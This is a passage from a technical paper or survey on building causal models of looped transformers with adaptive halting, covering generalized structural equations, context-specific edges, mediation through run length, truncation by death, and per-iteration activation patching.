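Patching software can violate the last condition. Suppose attaching the code that replaces activations also switches off early stopping. Copying the base run's own h(1) back into it should change nothing, but it would turn the third state from ⊥ into (4, −1). Analysts can test for this by patching a run with its own values.

Ibeling and Icard also prove a result about models in which each variable depends only on variables one time step earlier. In such a model, any influence over a longer gap passes through some variable in between. The states of the six-node machine have this property, so replacing all of h(2) removes every influence of h(1) on later states. A network lacks the property if it feeds its input into every iteration, or if it averages its states as Adaptive Computation Time does. The analyst can restore the property by adding variables that carry the input or the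 running average from one iteration to the next.

### Specifying the outcomes directly

Peters and Halpern go further and remove the equations. Their generalized structural-equations model, or GSEM, specifies the result of each intervention without a mechanism that produces it. Halpern and Peters (2022), in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, restate the definition, which has two parts:

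M = (S, **F**), with S = (U, V, R, I)

U contains the variables that come from outside the model, such as the network's input, and V contains those that the model describes. R gives their possible values, and I is a set of allowed interventions. The function **F** takes an input and an allowed intervention and returns a set of outcomes, each of which assigns a value to every variable in V. The only requirement is that if an intervention sets X to x, X equals x in every outcome.

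For the six-node machine, the analyst can fill in **F** by running the machine. With the base input (1, 2) and no intervention, the outcome has nodes 1, 2, 3, ⊥, … and output 3. With r(1) ← 3, it has nodes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, ⊥, … and output 5. If the analyst allows only interventions on iteration 1, which every run with at least one hop reaches, the model need not specify the effect of changing an iteration that did not take place.

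The set I is the same for every input, so it cannot allow v(3) ← 1 for the source run and forbid it for the base run. The analyst could let **F** return no outcomes in the forbidden case, but then "the output is 3" and "the output is 1" would both be true, because Halpern and Peters count a statement about an intervention as true if it holds in every outcome. It is safer to give the output a special value, such as the "error" value that Peters and Halpern consider for systems of differential equations that have no solution beyond some point in time.

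A GSEM can have a single output variable y even if the loop has no maximum length. Halpern and Peters call a GSEM acyclic if its variables have an order in which changing a later one never affects the earlier ones. Their definition allows infinitely many variables to come before a given variable, so y can come after all the iterations. Ibeling and Icard's time map rules this out, because only finitely many times can precede any given time.

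GSEMs can also represent situations that ordinary causal models cannot. In Peters and Halpern's example, Suzy turns over one of two shells, one of which hides a dollar, and the house then turns over the other. Both shells end up turned over whichever one she chose, but she wins only if she chose the one with the dollar. A GSEM can give both results because its outcomes depend on the intervention itself, while an equation for her winnings that depends only on the two shells cannot.

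Peters and Halpern point out that an ordinary model would work if it had another variable for Suzy's choice, although they consider this variable redundant. An analyst who finds such a case in a neural network should first suspect a missing variable, such as a running total of halting scores.

The drawback of this freedom is that a GSEM has no causal graph, so the graphical methods for causal models do not apply. The result of one intervention also need not constrain the result of another. In an ordinary model, if setting X to 1 makes W equal 5, then setting X to 1 and W to 5 gives the same outcome. A GSEM can violate this rule, so a table of outcomes doesn't predict what the network would do under interventions that aren't in the table. Peters and Halpern show that a GSEM with finitely many variables and values is equivalent to an ordinary model if it allows all interventions and satisfies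 a set of axioms that includes this rule.

### Parents that depend on values

With or without a cap, the equation y = v(N) connects the output to every node that could become the answer, although each run uses only one of them. A causal graph with all these edges is correct but uninformative.

Probability theory has a way to describe edges that matter only some of the time. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables in which each variable's probabilities depend on its parents, the variables with edges into it. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, define X and Y as independent in a context c, given Z, if

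P(X | Z, c, Y) = P(X | Z, c)

whenever Y, Z and c can occur together. A context is an assignment of particular values to some variables. If a parent makes no difference to X in a context, the edge from it to X is vacuous there. Removing all such edges leaves a smaller graph for that context, and the usual graphical tests for independence apply to it.

In the six-node machine, N = 2 is a context in which the output equals v(2) and the edges to the output from v(1), v(3) and v(4) are vacuous. Node v(1) still affects the output, but only through v(2).

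Listing only the relevant node for each N also makes the description shorter. With a cap of 4, and leaving ⊥ aside, a table that does this has 4 × 6 = 24 rows, whereas a table of the output for every combination of N and four nodes has 4 × 6⁴ = 5,184. *Exploiting Contextual Independence In Probabilistic Inference* (2011) uses this principle to define a kind of network in which each variable has a list of contexts that covers every case without overlap. The number of contexts can be exponentially smaller than the number of combinations of parents' values.

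Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005), in *Approximate Inference for Infinite Contingent Bayesian Networks*, applied the idea to networks that can have infinitely many variables and even cycles. In their contingent Bayesian network, each edge has a label with the condition under which it is active. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, define the conditions by giving each variable a decision tree. The tree for the output of the six-node machine is

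if r(0) = 0, then v(0); otherwise, if r(1) = 0, then v(1); otherwise, if r(2) = 0, then v(2); and so on

The edge from v(t) to y is active when N = t, and the edge from r(t) to y is active when N is at least t. Arora and colleagues call variables like r(t) switching parents, because they can change which other variables are parents. The theory is probabilistic, but it applies to a deterministic network if each mechanism assigns its result a probability of 1. An intervention then replaces a variable's decision tree with a fixed value.

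Setting v(3) to 1 in the base run leaves the output at 3, because the edge from v(3) is inactive. Setting r(1) to 3 activates the edge from v(4), and the output becomes 5. The ⊥ version that reads its output at iteration N gives the same results, but here the labels explain them. Milch and Russell, in a chapter on probability models with unknown objects, point out that a variable's active edges can change only if one of its active parents changes. In the base run, the output's active parents are v(2) and the hop counts r(0), r(1) and r(2), so an intervention has to affect one of these hop counts to change where the output comes from.

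The single output variable is no longer a problem if every run stops. Milch and Russell's theorem requires each possible world to have an order of the variables in which everything a variable actually uses comes before it, but the order can differ between worlds. For a run of the six-node machine, the analyst can put the states up to iteration N first, then the output, then the infinitely many unused states. The output comes after three states in the base run and after five in the source run. A run that circles forever has no such order, because the run never reaches an iteration with no hops left.

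Milch and Russell also give the value "null" to variables of objects that do not exist. In their example of a database of publications, some assignments of values describe no possible world, such as one with 100 publications but titles for 200. Setting v(3) to 1 in the base run creates the same kind of assignment, with two iterations but a node for the third. Their probability model can give such assignments zero probability, but a causal model must define what follows from them if the analyst allows the intervention.

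Undefined values can also cause errors when an analyst reuses them after changing another variable. In an example from Arora and colleagues, a detected aircraft is either a helicopter, which has a rotor length, or a plane, for which the rotor length is null. A common sampling method sets the rotor length to null while the aircraft is a plane, then keeps that value when testing whether the aircraft could be a helicopter. A helicopter cannot have a null rotor length, so the method never properly tests that possibility. Arora and colleagues instead discard such variables and draw them again after changing the type of aircraft. For the same reason, an analyst who changes r(1) from 1 to 3 has to recompute the third and fourth states instead of keeping their undefined values from the original run.

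Labelled edges are particularly useful when each token stops independently, because the labels can record how the cache works. Suppose token B, in its third iteration, reads from an earlier token A. The edge from A's third iteration is active whenever A ran for at least three iterations if the cache copies, but only when A stopped after exactly three iterations if the cache overwrites.

Boutilier and colleagues warn that a decision tree may not show every independence, because the order in which it tests variables can obscure some. This matters less for a halting rule, which already tests the iterations in order. A greater practical difficulty is that the analyst needs to know the conditions exactly, including any that come from the cache or the serving software.

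### A graph of one run and a model of other runs

Keeping only the edges that are active in the base run leaves a small graph, in which nodes and hop counts lead from iteration 0 to iteration 2 and then to the output. This graph accurately describes how the run produced 3, but it cannot predict the effect of setting r(1) to 3, because the third and fourth iterations are missing. The full model can, because it includes the conditions under which those iterations would take place.

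Researchers who study physical systems have separated these two kinds of graph more carefully. In *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables*, Günther, Popescu and colleagues (2024) consider systems whose causal links depend on a context that the system itself influences. In one of their examples, heat flux affects soil moisture only when the soil is dry, but rain can make dry soil wet. Run length is such a context because the network's own states determine it.

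Rabel, Günther and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Modeling in Multi-Context Systems*, illustrate the problem with a quantity Y that depends on temperature, but only above freezing. In winter data, where the temperature never rises above freezing, it appears to have no effect on Y. Yet the mechanism is the same in winter as in summer, and a warm winter day would show the effect.

They therefore define two graphs for a context R = r. Both use the mechanisms with R set to r, and both include an edge from X to Y if Y's mechanism varies with X over a given range of values. That range covers the values that occur when R = r for the descriptive graph, and the values that occur in any context for the physical graph. The physical graph therefore has every edge in the descriptive graph and may have others.

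For the six-node machine, the context can be a run length of 2, with the output defined as y = v(N) and a cap of 4.

| Edge | Present when all runs count | Descriptive graph for N = 2 | Physical graph for N = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v(1) → v(2) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| v(2) → v(3) | Yes | No | Yes |
| v(4) → y | Yes | No | No |

The edge from v(2) to v(3) is missing from the descriptive graph because runs of length 2 never have hops left after iteration 2. The mechanism for making the next hop is intact, and changing r(2) would activate it. The edge from v(4) to the output is missing from both graphs because setting N to 2 makes the output come from v(2), regardless of v(4). An analyst who sees only runs of length 2 cannot distinguish these cases from the data, but could do so using the halting rule and runs of other lengths.

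Restricting the data to one run length can also create false relations. Günther and colleagues show that two independent variables that both influence the context can become statistically dependent within one context. Suppose a network runs for one iteration, plus one more if a sentence contains a negation and one more if it contains a rare word. Every sentence that takes exactly two iterations then has exactly one of these features, so the features are perfectly negatively correlated among those sentences, even if they are independent in the full set. Neither context-specific graph contains an edge between them, because neither feature affects the other. An analyst who looks for correlations among runs of equal length could still mistake this one for part of the network's computation.

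### What should decide the choice

If the network has a low maximum number of iterations, padding shorter runs to that length is usually enough. The right filler depends on the code. Copying the last state suits a network that carries stopped states forward and reads its answer from the last position. If the code keeps iterating after the stopping point, as Ouro's released version does, the filler should be the states it computes there. If the network stops computing when it exits, the unused states should be set to ⊥. The same weights can need different fillers in different software, since some software may keep updating tokens after they stop, as in the batches that Wu and colleagues ran.

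For a loop with no maximum number of iterations, the choice depends mainly on what the analyst wants to do with the model. Ibeling and Icard's equations are the most direct way to predict the results of new interventions, as long as each iteration has its own answer variable. Labelled edges are clearer when the analyst wants to trace which states a particular token used. A GSEM is most useful when the analyst can run a limited set of interventions but doesn't know the mechanisms behind them. Whichever model is chosen, experiments still need a time limit. A run that reaches the limit should count as unfinished, because scoring its latest state as an answer would bring back an arbitrary maximum.

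An analyst needs more than a graph of one run to answer questions about iterations that did not happen. Answering "What would the output be if three hops were left?" requires a model that recomputes the later states. To answer "What would the third iteration have computed?", the analyst has to apply the block again, since ⊥ contains no information about the answer. The block does produce this result, but training may have had little effect on it. PonderNet's loss, for example, gives almost no weight to an iteration that the network almost never reaches.

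## What an intervention does to the stopping point

The halting rule depends on the state, so an intervention on the state can change how many more iterations the network runs. The analyst can leave halting free, so that the network recomputes its stopping decisions from the altered states, or hold the number of iterations fixed at that of the base run, even if the altered states would have led to a different number.

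### Free and fixed halting in the six-node machine

The base run starts at node 1 with two hops and outputs 3. The source run starts at node 4 with four hops and outputs 2. After iteration 1, the base state is (2, 1) and the source state is (5, 3). The analyst can then copy all or part of the source state into the base run.

| Copied from the source | New state | Output with halting free | Output with halting fixed |
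|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (5, 3) | 2, after four iterations | 6, after two |
| Node only | (5, 1) | 6, after two | 6, after two |
| Hops left only | (2, 3) | 5, after four | 3, after two |

Free halting shows what the machine would have done if its state after iteration 1 had been the altered one, including any consequences such as a longer run. Fixed halting shows only whether the copied information affects the output in some way other than by changing the run length. As before, the hop count has an effect only with free halting, because it determines only when the walk ends.

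Copying the whole state reveals little about how the machine works. The state contains everything that one iteration passes to the next, so the base run turns into the source run. It ends at the source's output, 2, if halting is free, and at the source's node after iteration 2 if halting is fixed. Any other network whose state contains everything passed between iterations would behave the same way, so the experiment mainly tests the patching code. It is more informative when the block also receives the input at every iteration, or when the halting rule keeps a running total, because the copy then leaves part of the base run unchanged.

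Copying only the node with halting free gives the same output, 6, as copying the whole state with halting fixed. The outputs match because the node does not affect the run length, and the hop count does not affect which node comes next. If the outputs differed in a trained network, at least one of these conditions would be false.

### Run length as a mediator

Mediation analysis divides the effect of a cause into a part that passes through an intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that does not. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2001) describes a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease the drug is meant to treat. In a looped network, the inserted state can be the cause and the run length can be the mediator.

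Let x\* be the base run's own state after iteration 1, and x the inserted state. N(x) is the run length that follows from x with halting free, and Y(x, n) is the output when the state is x and the run has n iterations. For a single input, Pearl's definitions become:

Total effect = Y(x, N(x)) − Y(x\*, N(x\*))

Controlled direct effect at n = Y(x, n) − Y(x\*, n)

Natural direct effect = Y(x, N(x\*)) − Y(x\*, N(x\*))

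Natural indirect effect = Y(x\*, N(x)) − Y(x\*, N(x\*))

Holding each input's number of iterations at its original value measures the natural direct effect. The controlled direct effect instead imposes the same number of iterations, n, on every input. The analyst can average either effect over inputs.

When the analyst copies the whole state, the machine has these outputs:

| State after iteration 1 | Output at N = 2 | Output at N = 4 |
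|---|---|---|
| Base, (2, 1) | 3 | 5 |
| Source, (5, 3) | 6 | 2 |

Node numbers start again after 6, so it makes sense to measure differences in steps around the cycle. The natural direct effect is three steps, from 3 to 6, and the natural indirect effect is two steps, from 3 to 5. The total effect is five steps, from 3 round to 2, which is the sum of the direct and indirect effects. In a language model, Y could be the log-probability of a particular answer, which can be subtracted directly.

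The direct and indirect effects do not always sum to the total effect. Suppose node 6 led back to itself, so that every walk ended there. The inserted state would then give output 6 at either length, for a total effect of three steps. The direct effect would still be three steps and the indirect effect two, because extra iterations would advance the base run but leave the altered run at node 6. The controlled direct effect would also depend on the length, falling from three steps at n = 2 to two at n = 3 and one at n = 4.

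Vansteelandt, in *Mediation analysis*, gives another definition of the indirect effect, which Robins and Greenland introduced. It is the total effect minus the natural direct effect:

Total indirect effect = Y(x, N(x)) − Y(x, N(x\*))

This version always adds up, and it is zero in the modified machine. Vansteelandt notes that controlled direct effects have no similar result.

The two indirect effects also require different experiments. Pearl's version requires running the base state for four iterations, which takes the machine past its stopping point to (5, −2), a state it never enters in normal use. The other version requires only the altered run's output after its second iteration, which that run completes anyway. If an intervention shortens the run, the natural direct effect, rather than Pearl's indirect effect, requires running the machine past its stopping point. In both cases, the analyst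 can avoid running past the stopping point by comparing the two runs at the shorter run's length, then separately measuring what the longer run's extra iterations change.

The natural direct effect can be zero even when the altered information matters. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero for this patient, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not. Similarly, a base run might stop after two iterations when a feature matters only from the third onwards. Altering the feature would have no effect if the run still stopped after two iterations, but a controlled comparison at n = 3 would show one.

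Pearl points out that natural effects are hard to measure in people because the same patients would have to be tested under both conditions. Researchers can run the same network under both conditions. If the code keeps iterating after the stopping point, as Ouro's released version does, one run from each state gives the outputs after every number of iterations. The exception is generated text, where the stopping point can change later tokens.

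### Intervening on the halting decision

The analyst can also set the run length directly. Popescu and colleagues did this with forced exits, in which they ignored the halting rule and took the prediction after a chosen iteration. One of their small arithmetic networks, trained with a gate, was 75.4% accurate when the gate stopped it after an average of 1.59 iterations. Forcing it to run all six raised its accuracy only to 76.1%. Early stopping therefore explains very little of this network's error. A network trained without a gate was 100% accurate both after six iterations and when a confidence rule stopped it after an average of 1.26 iterations.

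For the smaller Ouro model, using the answer from the fourth iteration instead of the iteration chosen by the gate raised accuracy by between 0.5 points (on CommonsenseQA) and 1.6 points (on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions). Extra iterations may correct some answers and spoil others, so the share of individual answers that change could be larger than these net gains and is worth measuring.

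Pagadala recorded, for each question and iteration, whether the model's answer stayed the same at every later iteration. Where it did, forcing more iterations does not change the answer. This is difficult to predict, and the classifier Pagadala trained for it stopped the model before the fourth iteration on most questions in Social IQa, a benchmark not used in developing the classifier. Overall accuracy on that benchmark fell by 3.26 points. Pagadala also cites a study by Olszowiec and colleagues in which, for most of eight looped models, most generated tokens had their final prediction after one iteration. Changing only the number of iterations for such a token would not change its own prediction.

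Forcing a run to continue for one more iteration is different from fixing its length. Suppose the analyst overrides the six-node machine's decision to stop after iteration 2 of the base run, but leaves its later decisions free. The next state is (4, −1). The machine stops only when exactly zero hops are left, so it never stops. Fixing the length by setting N to 3 would instead give output 4.

When an intervention overrides one decision to stop, the number of extra iterations depends on the halting rule. Ouro's cumulative probability of stopping never falls, so the run would stop after one extra iteration. PonderNet would make another random draw after each extra iteration to decide whether to stop, so the number would vary. Huginn would stop the next time its prediction changed little enough between iterations.

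In Adaptive Computation Time, the effect of an intervention also depends on whether the analyst changes the stopping decision or a score. In the earlier example, the scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the outputs of the three iterations are 10, 20 and 30, and the final output is 20. Overriding the decision so that the run stops after iteration 2 gives weights of 0.3 and 0.7, and an output of 17. Raising the first score to 0.6 also stops the run after iteration 2, but the output is 14, because the first iteration now has more weight. Changing a score therefore does not isolate the effect of run length.

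### Intervening on an iteration that the base run never reaches

The source run's state after iteration 3 is (1, 1). The base run stops after iteration 2, so the analyst has to decide what it means to insert that state at the same point in the base run.

If the network stops computing when it exits, the simplest answer is that an intervention on a later iteration has no effect and the output stays at 3. This is accurate, but it can make averages misleading. If a quarter of inputs reach iteration 3, and the intervention changes the output for all of them, it changes the output for only 25% of all inputs. An analyst could mistake this strong effect on an iteration that few inputs reach for a weak effect.

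Alternatively, the analyst can override the stop and let the run continue from the inserted state. The run then goes from (1, 1) to (2, 0) and outputs 2 after four iterations. Comparing this with the original output of 3 would mix the effects of two interventions, overriding the stop and replacing a state. Forcing the base run to four iterations without inserting anything gives 5. So the extra iterations change the output from 3 to 5, and the inserted state changes it from 5 to 2.

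The third option is to exclude base runs that do not reach iteration 3. This does not bias the comparison, because the intervention comes too late to affect whether the base run gets that far. The result applies only to inputs whose base runs reach iteration 3, so the analyst should report the share of inputs that meet this condition.

Excluding runs is less safe when the intervention comes early and the measurement comes late. Suppose the analyst copies the whole source state at iteration 1 and wants to compare the nodes after iteration 3. The altered run is at node 1, but the unaltered run has already stopped, so the intervention determines whether there is anything to measure.

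### Truncation by death

Statisticians call this problem truncation by death. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, invents a trial of a drug meant to improve patients' quality of life two years later. Some patients die before then, so their quality of life is undefined. Rubin divides the patients into four groups according to whether they would survive if given the drug and whether they would survive if not given it.

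| Share of patients | Quality of life with the drug | Quality of life without it | Equivalent for a pair of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 900 | 700 | Both reach the iteration |
| 40% | 600 | Undefined | Only the altered run reaches it |
| 20% | Undefined | 800 | Only the unaltered run reaches it |
| 20% | Undefined | Undefined | Neither reaches it |

The survivors who took the drug come from the first two groups and average 700. The survivors who did not take it come from the first and third groups and average 750. The drug therefore seems to reduce quality of life by 50 points, although it adds 200 in the only group where both values exist. *Identification multiplicity across study designs* (2026) explains that such a comparison is between two different populations. An analyst would make the same mistake by comparing the average over all altered runs that reach iteration 3 with the average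 over all unaltered runs that do.

Rubin also argues against giving the dead a value of zero. If the four groups were equal in size, the average effect would then be (200 + 600 − 800 + 0) / 4 = 0, which would hide the benefit to the first group. Filling unreached iterations with zeros creates the same problem, because the average then depends on an arbitrary choice of how to weigh stopping against the quantity of interest.

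Frangakis and Rubin proposed principal stratification in 2002 as a solution. As the lecture slides *Principal Stratification* (2018) explain, the method groups units by the pair (S(0), S(1)), where S(0) indicates whether the unit survives without the treatment and S(1) whether it survives with it. The treatment cannot move a unit to another group, because the pair already covers both conditions. A comparison within a group is therefore a causal effect. For the group that survives either way, it is called the survivor average causal effect. In a looped network, with Y_t for a quantity measured after iteration t, this becomes

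E[Y_t(x) − Y_t(x\*) | N(x) ≥ t and N(x\*) ≥ t]

The average is over pairs of runs in which both the altered and the unaltered run reach iteration t.

In medicine, the main difficulty is that nobody knows which patients belong to this group. A randomized trial shows how many patients survive with the drug and how many without it, but not how many would survive in both cases. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* adds that estimating the effect depends on assumptions that no real experiment can test. This difficulty mostly disappears for a network because the analyst can run every input under both conditions and record both lengths, so each pair's group is known.

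A stopped network also differs from a dead patient in that the analyst can apply the block again, although the block may not have been trained to continue from there.

Other limits of the method do carry over. The effect applies only to inputs for which both runs are long enough, and these may be few or unusual. This group also changes with the iteration, just as the group of survivors changes over a long trial, which *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time* (2026) discusses. The effect after iteration 2 might be measured on nearly all inputs, and the effect after iteration 7 only on the hardest ones. A graph of these effects could then rise even if the effect on each input stayed the same across iterations. To avoid this, the analyst can measure every effect on the same inputs, those for which both runs reach iteration 7.

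Principal stratification is one of five strategies in a 2019 framework for clinical trials from an international council of drug regulators and manufacturers. *Interpreting the Estimand Framework From a Causal Inference Perspective* (Zeng, 2026) lists all five, and each has an approximate counterpart for loops.

| Strategy in a trial | Approximate counterpart in a looped network |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Leave halting free and compare the final outputs |
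| Hypothetical | Force both runs to reach the iteration |
| Composite variable | Treat stopping before the iteration as an outcome with its own score |
| While on treatment | Summarize each run up to its own stopping point |
| Principal stratum | Use only pairs in which both runs reach the iteration |

The fourth strategy can produce an effect from run length alone. Zhao, Stensrud and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference for All*, cite an earlier result that averages over each patient's own survival time can differ between treatments even when the treatment has no direct effect on the outcome. The same thing happens in the six-node machine when the analyst copies only the hop count. The two runs are at the same node after every iteration they share, but the base run visits only nodes 2 and 3, which average 2.5, while the altered run visits nodes 2, 3, 4 and 5, which average 3.5.

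Zhao and colleagues propose dividing each patient's time into the period when the patient would be alive under either treatment and the extra period when the patient would be alive under only one. This avoids discarding patients who would survive longer under one treatment. For the whole-state copy, the shared period ends after iteration 2, where the base run is at node 3 and the altered run is at node 6. The altered run then continues for two extra iterations, at nodes 1 and 2.

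Zhao and colleagues warn that comparing patients at the end of the shared period can be unfair to the treatment with shorter survival, because it measures those patients just before death. In a loop, the comparison may instead be unfair to the longer run. The base run's 3 is its final answer, while the altered run's 6 is only the halfway point of a four-hop walk.

They also discuss separable effects, which treat a drug as two components, one that affects the outcome directly and one that affects survival. Measuring these effects fully would take a trial with four arms, one for each combination of the components. Such trials are usually hypothetical because real drugs are difficult to split. In the six-node machine, the node and the hop count are such components. The four arms are the unaltered base run and the three interventions in this section's first table, with halting free, and their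 outputs are 3, 6, 5 and 2.

This gives the same four values as the mediation analysis without forcing any run past its end. Copying only the hop count takes the machine to (5, 0), where it stops by itself, whereas forcing the base run to four iterations takes it to (5, −2). A trained network may not have such separate components. To test whether it does, the analyst can check that changing the supposed outcome component leaves the run length unchanged, and that changing the supposed halting component leaves the output unchanged when halting is fixed.

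### Discontinuous run lengths

In Adaptive Computation Time, a tiny change in a halting score can add or remove an iteration. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (Figurnov, Sobolev and Vetrov, 2017) considers a network whose scores after the first are all 1/3. When the first score rises past about 0.323, the number of iterations, N, falls from 4 to 3, and the ponder cost N + R falls from 4.01 to 3.34. N is constant between such points, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An analyst who estimates the effects of interventions from gradients, without running the interventions, will miss their effect on N.

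As in the earlier example, the output hardly changes at this jump, whereas the weights can shift substantially without changing N. The run length is therefore a poor mediator in these networks, and the full set of weights p(t) is a better one. With stars for the base run, the natural direct effect is then

Σ p\*(t) · y(t) − Σ p\*(t) · y\*(t)

Holding only N fixed can produce a negative weight. If the first score in the earlier example rises from 0.3 to 0.7 and halting is left free, the network stops after two iterations and outputs 13. If the analyst instead imposes the original three iterations and recomputes the weights, they are 0.7, 0.4 and −0.1, and the output is 12. Holding the weights fixed leaves the output at 20, which correctly shows that this change acts only through the halting mechanism.

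In networks trained with Adaptive Computation Time, replacing the weighted average with a simple exit gives N a clearer meaning but changes the computation that the analyst set out to study. Figurnov and colleagues tried this replacement on image classifiers by stopping as soon as a score exceeded 0.5. The classifiers trained with Adaptive Computation Time lost at least 5% of their accuracy, while those trained with the group's own probabilistic method performed almost as well as before.

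### Random stopping

To share randomness between the base and altered runs of a network that stops randomly, the analyst must reuse the random numbers, not the stopping decisions they produced. Suppose the network stops when an iteration's random number is below its stopping probability. If the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 1, and the first two random numbers are 0.3 and 0.4, the base run stops after iteration 2. If an intervention then raises the first probability to 0.35, the altered run stops after iteration 1 with the same random numbers. If the analyst reuses the decisions instead, the altered run still stops after iteration 2, because the analyst has accidentally held the stopping point fixed.

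Even with shared random numbers, the way the software draws them affects which runs change length. If it draws a separate number for each step, 15% of runs in this example change length. If it instead draws one number at the start and uses it to select N from the cumulative probabilities (0.2, 0.6 and 1 before the intervention, and 0.35, 0.675 and 1 after it), 22.5% of runs change length. The average length falls from 2.2 to 1.975 either way, but some runs lose two iterations with separate draws, while none loses more than one with a single draw.

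When the stopping point is sampled at random, part of the problem that medical trials have returns. The stopping probabilities determine how often each run length occurs under each condition, but not which length under one condition corresponds to which length under the other. Statements about individual runs, including which ones would reach a given iteration under both conditions, therefore depend on the sampling method as well as the network. The average final output over many draws doesn't depend on the sampling method.

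### Stopping points for each token

When tokens stop independently, the mediator is a list of run lengths. An intervention on one token can change that token's run length, the keys and values that later tokens use, and then the later tokens' run lengths. "Halting held fixed" could mean fixing every token's run length or only that of the altered token.

Suppose token A normally stops after two iterations and token B after three, and an intervention on A makes it run for three. Fixing A at two iterations and letting B stop on its own shows whether A's altered states affect B when A runs no longer than usual. Fixing B at three and letting A stop on its own shows whether A affects B's prediction without changing how long B runs. Each additional token doubles the number of such combinations, so a practical approach is to start with one run where every token stops on its own and one where every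 iteration count is fixed, then let only the altered token stop on its own.

Fixing a token's number of iterations can also determine what other tokens can access. *LT2* (2026) describes a looped transformer that, like the Universal Transformer, freezes a position's state once that position stops. If an intervention holds a token at two iterations in this model, the token's second state stays in place while the other tokens continue.

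If an intervention changes one generated token, the text after it may also change, and the base run's iteration counts then belong to tokens that no longer exist. The analyst can avoid this by feeding the base run's text to both runs. The experiment then measures how the intervention changes the model's predictions for a given text. Finding out what the model would have written requires a separate run with free generation.

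## Intervening at one iteration or at several

In an ordinary transformer, changing the activations of layer 5 is a single intervention. In a looped transformer, the same layer runs in every iteration, so an analyst could change its activations in one iteration or in all the remaining ones. The analyst could also change the encoded input that some networks feed into every iteration, or edit the layer's weights, which all iterations share.

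A constructed loop whose state is a single number shows how much these interventions can differ:

h(t) = ½ · h(t−1) + e

The loop adds the encoded input e at every iteration. Suppose h(0) = 0, e = 4, and the output is the state after four iterations.

| Intervention | States after iterations 1 to 4 | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 6, 7, 7.5 | 0 |
| Add 4 after iteration 1 only | 8, 8, 8, 8 | +0.5 |
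| Add 4 after iteration 4 only | 4, 6, 7, 11.5 | +4 |
| Add 4 after every iteration | 8, 12, 14, 15 | +7.5 |
| Use e = 8 from iteration 3 onwards | 4, 6, 11, 13.5 | +6 |
| Change the weight from ½ to 1 | 4, 8, 12, 16 | +8.5 |

Adding 4 after iteration 1 has little effect because each later iteration halves the change. Changing e has a large effect even halfway through because the loop adds the new value at each remaining iteration.

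Editing a shared weight replaces the mechanism of every state at once, so the result cannot show which iteration mattered. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws a similar distinction for language models in general. Patching activations shows where information takes effect while a model runs, and patching weights gives evidence about which parameters that information comes from.

Shared weights also do not guarantee that every iteration performs the same computation. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* froze a network that follows paths through a graph and trained a small linear layer to alter the state before one extra iteration. With one version of this layer, the frozen block advanced by one node in 99.6% of cases, compared with 48.2% without the layer. With another version, the same block advanced by two nodes in 98.2% of cases. A result from one iteration may therefore not hold for another,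 where the state is different.

### An index for every firing

To say exactly what an intervention changes, the analyst needs a separate index for each firing, meaning one run of one layer. Wang and Reid number the firings in the order in which they happen. With k for the iteration and i for the layer within the repeated block, both counted from 0, the index v is

Ouro: v = 48k + i

Huginn: v = 2 + 4k + i

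The 2 in Huginn's formula accounts for the two layers that run before the loop. Layer 5 of Ouro has the indices 5, 53, 101 and 149. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also tracks a separate hidden state for each time a layer runs in Huginn.

A complete description of an intervention also gives the token position and how long the change lasts. Liang and colleagues specify both, as well as the place inside the block, because some of their patches last one iteration and others continue to the end of the run.

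The standard recorders mentioned earlier use a hook, a function that runs whenever a layer runs, to save activations under the layer's name. Because the name is the same at every iteration, they keep only the last one. In Ouro, each firing of layer 5 overwrites the one before, so the recording looks complete but contains only firing 149.

A hook that changes activations has the opposite problem, since it changes them all four times it fires unless the analyst adds a counter. An analyst who used both kinds of hook could insert a value from the source run's last iteration into every iteration of the base run, while describing the experiment as a patch of layer 5.

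Wang and Reid solve this by giving the software a list of stand-in layers, one for each firing, with hooks that respond only to that firing. They check that a layer's firings have different activations and that the last recorded state reproduces the model's own output. They also turn off gradient checkpointing, which saves memory by running layers a second time, because the extra runs would make the count of firings wrong. *The Ignition Index* (2026) describes a simpler method for recording Huginn, in which the repeated block's activations at each iteration are saved as separate "pseudo-layers".

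An experiment in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* shows how much the iteration index can matter. The researchers fine-tuned Ouro to work out who holds a letter after a series of transfers. The model answered none of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly without a trained steering layer, and 251 with it. Copying only the attention patterns of sixteen heads from the steered run into the fourth iteration of the unsteered run raised the unsteered score to 248. With patterns from the wrong iteration, the score stayed at zero, so an indexing error could have hidden the effect.

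### The Jacobian lens

Wang and Reid's experiments change concepts inside a network, so they need a way to find a concept among its activations. They use the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed for ordinary transformers. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each input on each output. The lens averages the Jacobians from firing v to a later target state over many texts:

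J(v) = E[∂h(target) / ∂h(v)]

To read a state, the analyst multiplies it by J(v) and applies the model's output layer, which gives a ranked list of words. The lens can also run in the other direction. If u is the vector that the output layer uses for a word, the word's direction at firing v is

d = J(v)ᵀu / ‖J(v)ᵀu‖

The analyst can add this direction d to a state h, or remove it by replacing h with h − (h · d)d. Swapping two concepts exchanges their amounts. If a state has 5 units along the direction for France and 1 along the direction for Italy, after the swap it has 1 unit for France and 5 for Italy, and the rest of the state doesn't change.

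The average can hide effects. If a change raises a later activation on half of the texts and lowers it equally on the others, the average effect is zero even though the change affects the activation on every text. Wang and Reid found that individual Jacobians differ more from one another as the distance to the target grows, in both ordinary and looped models.

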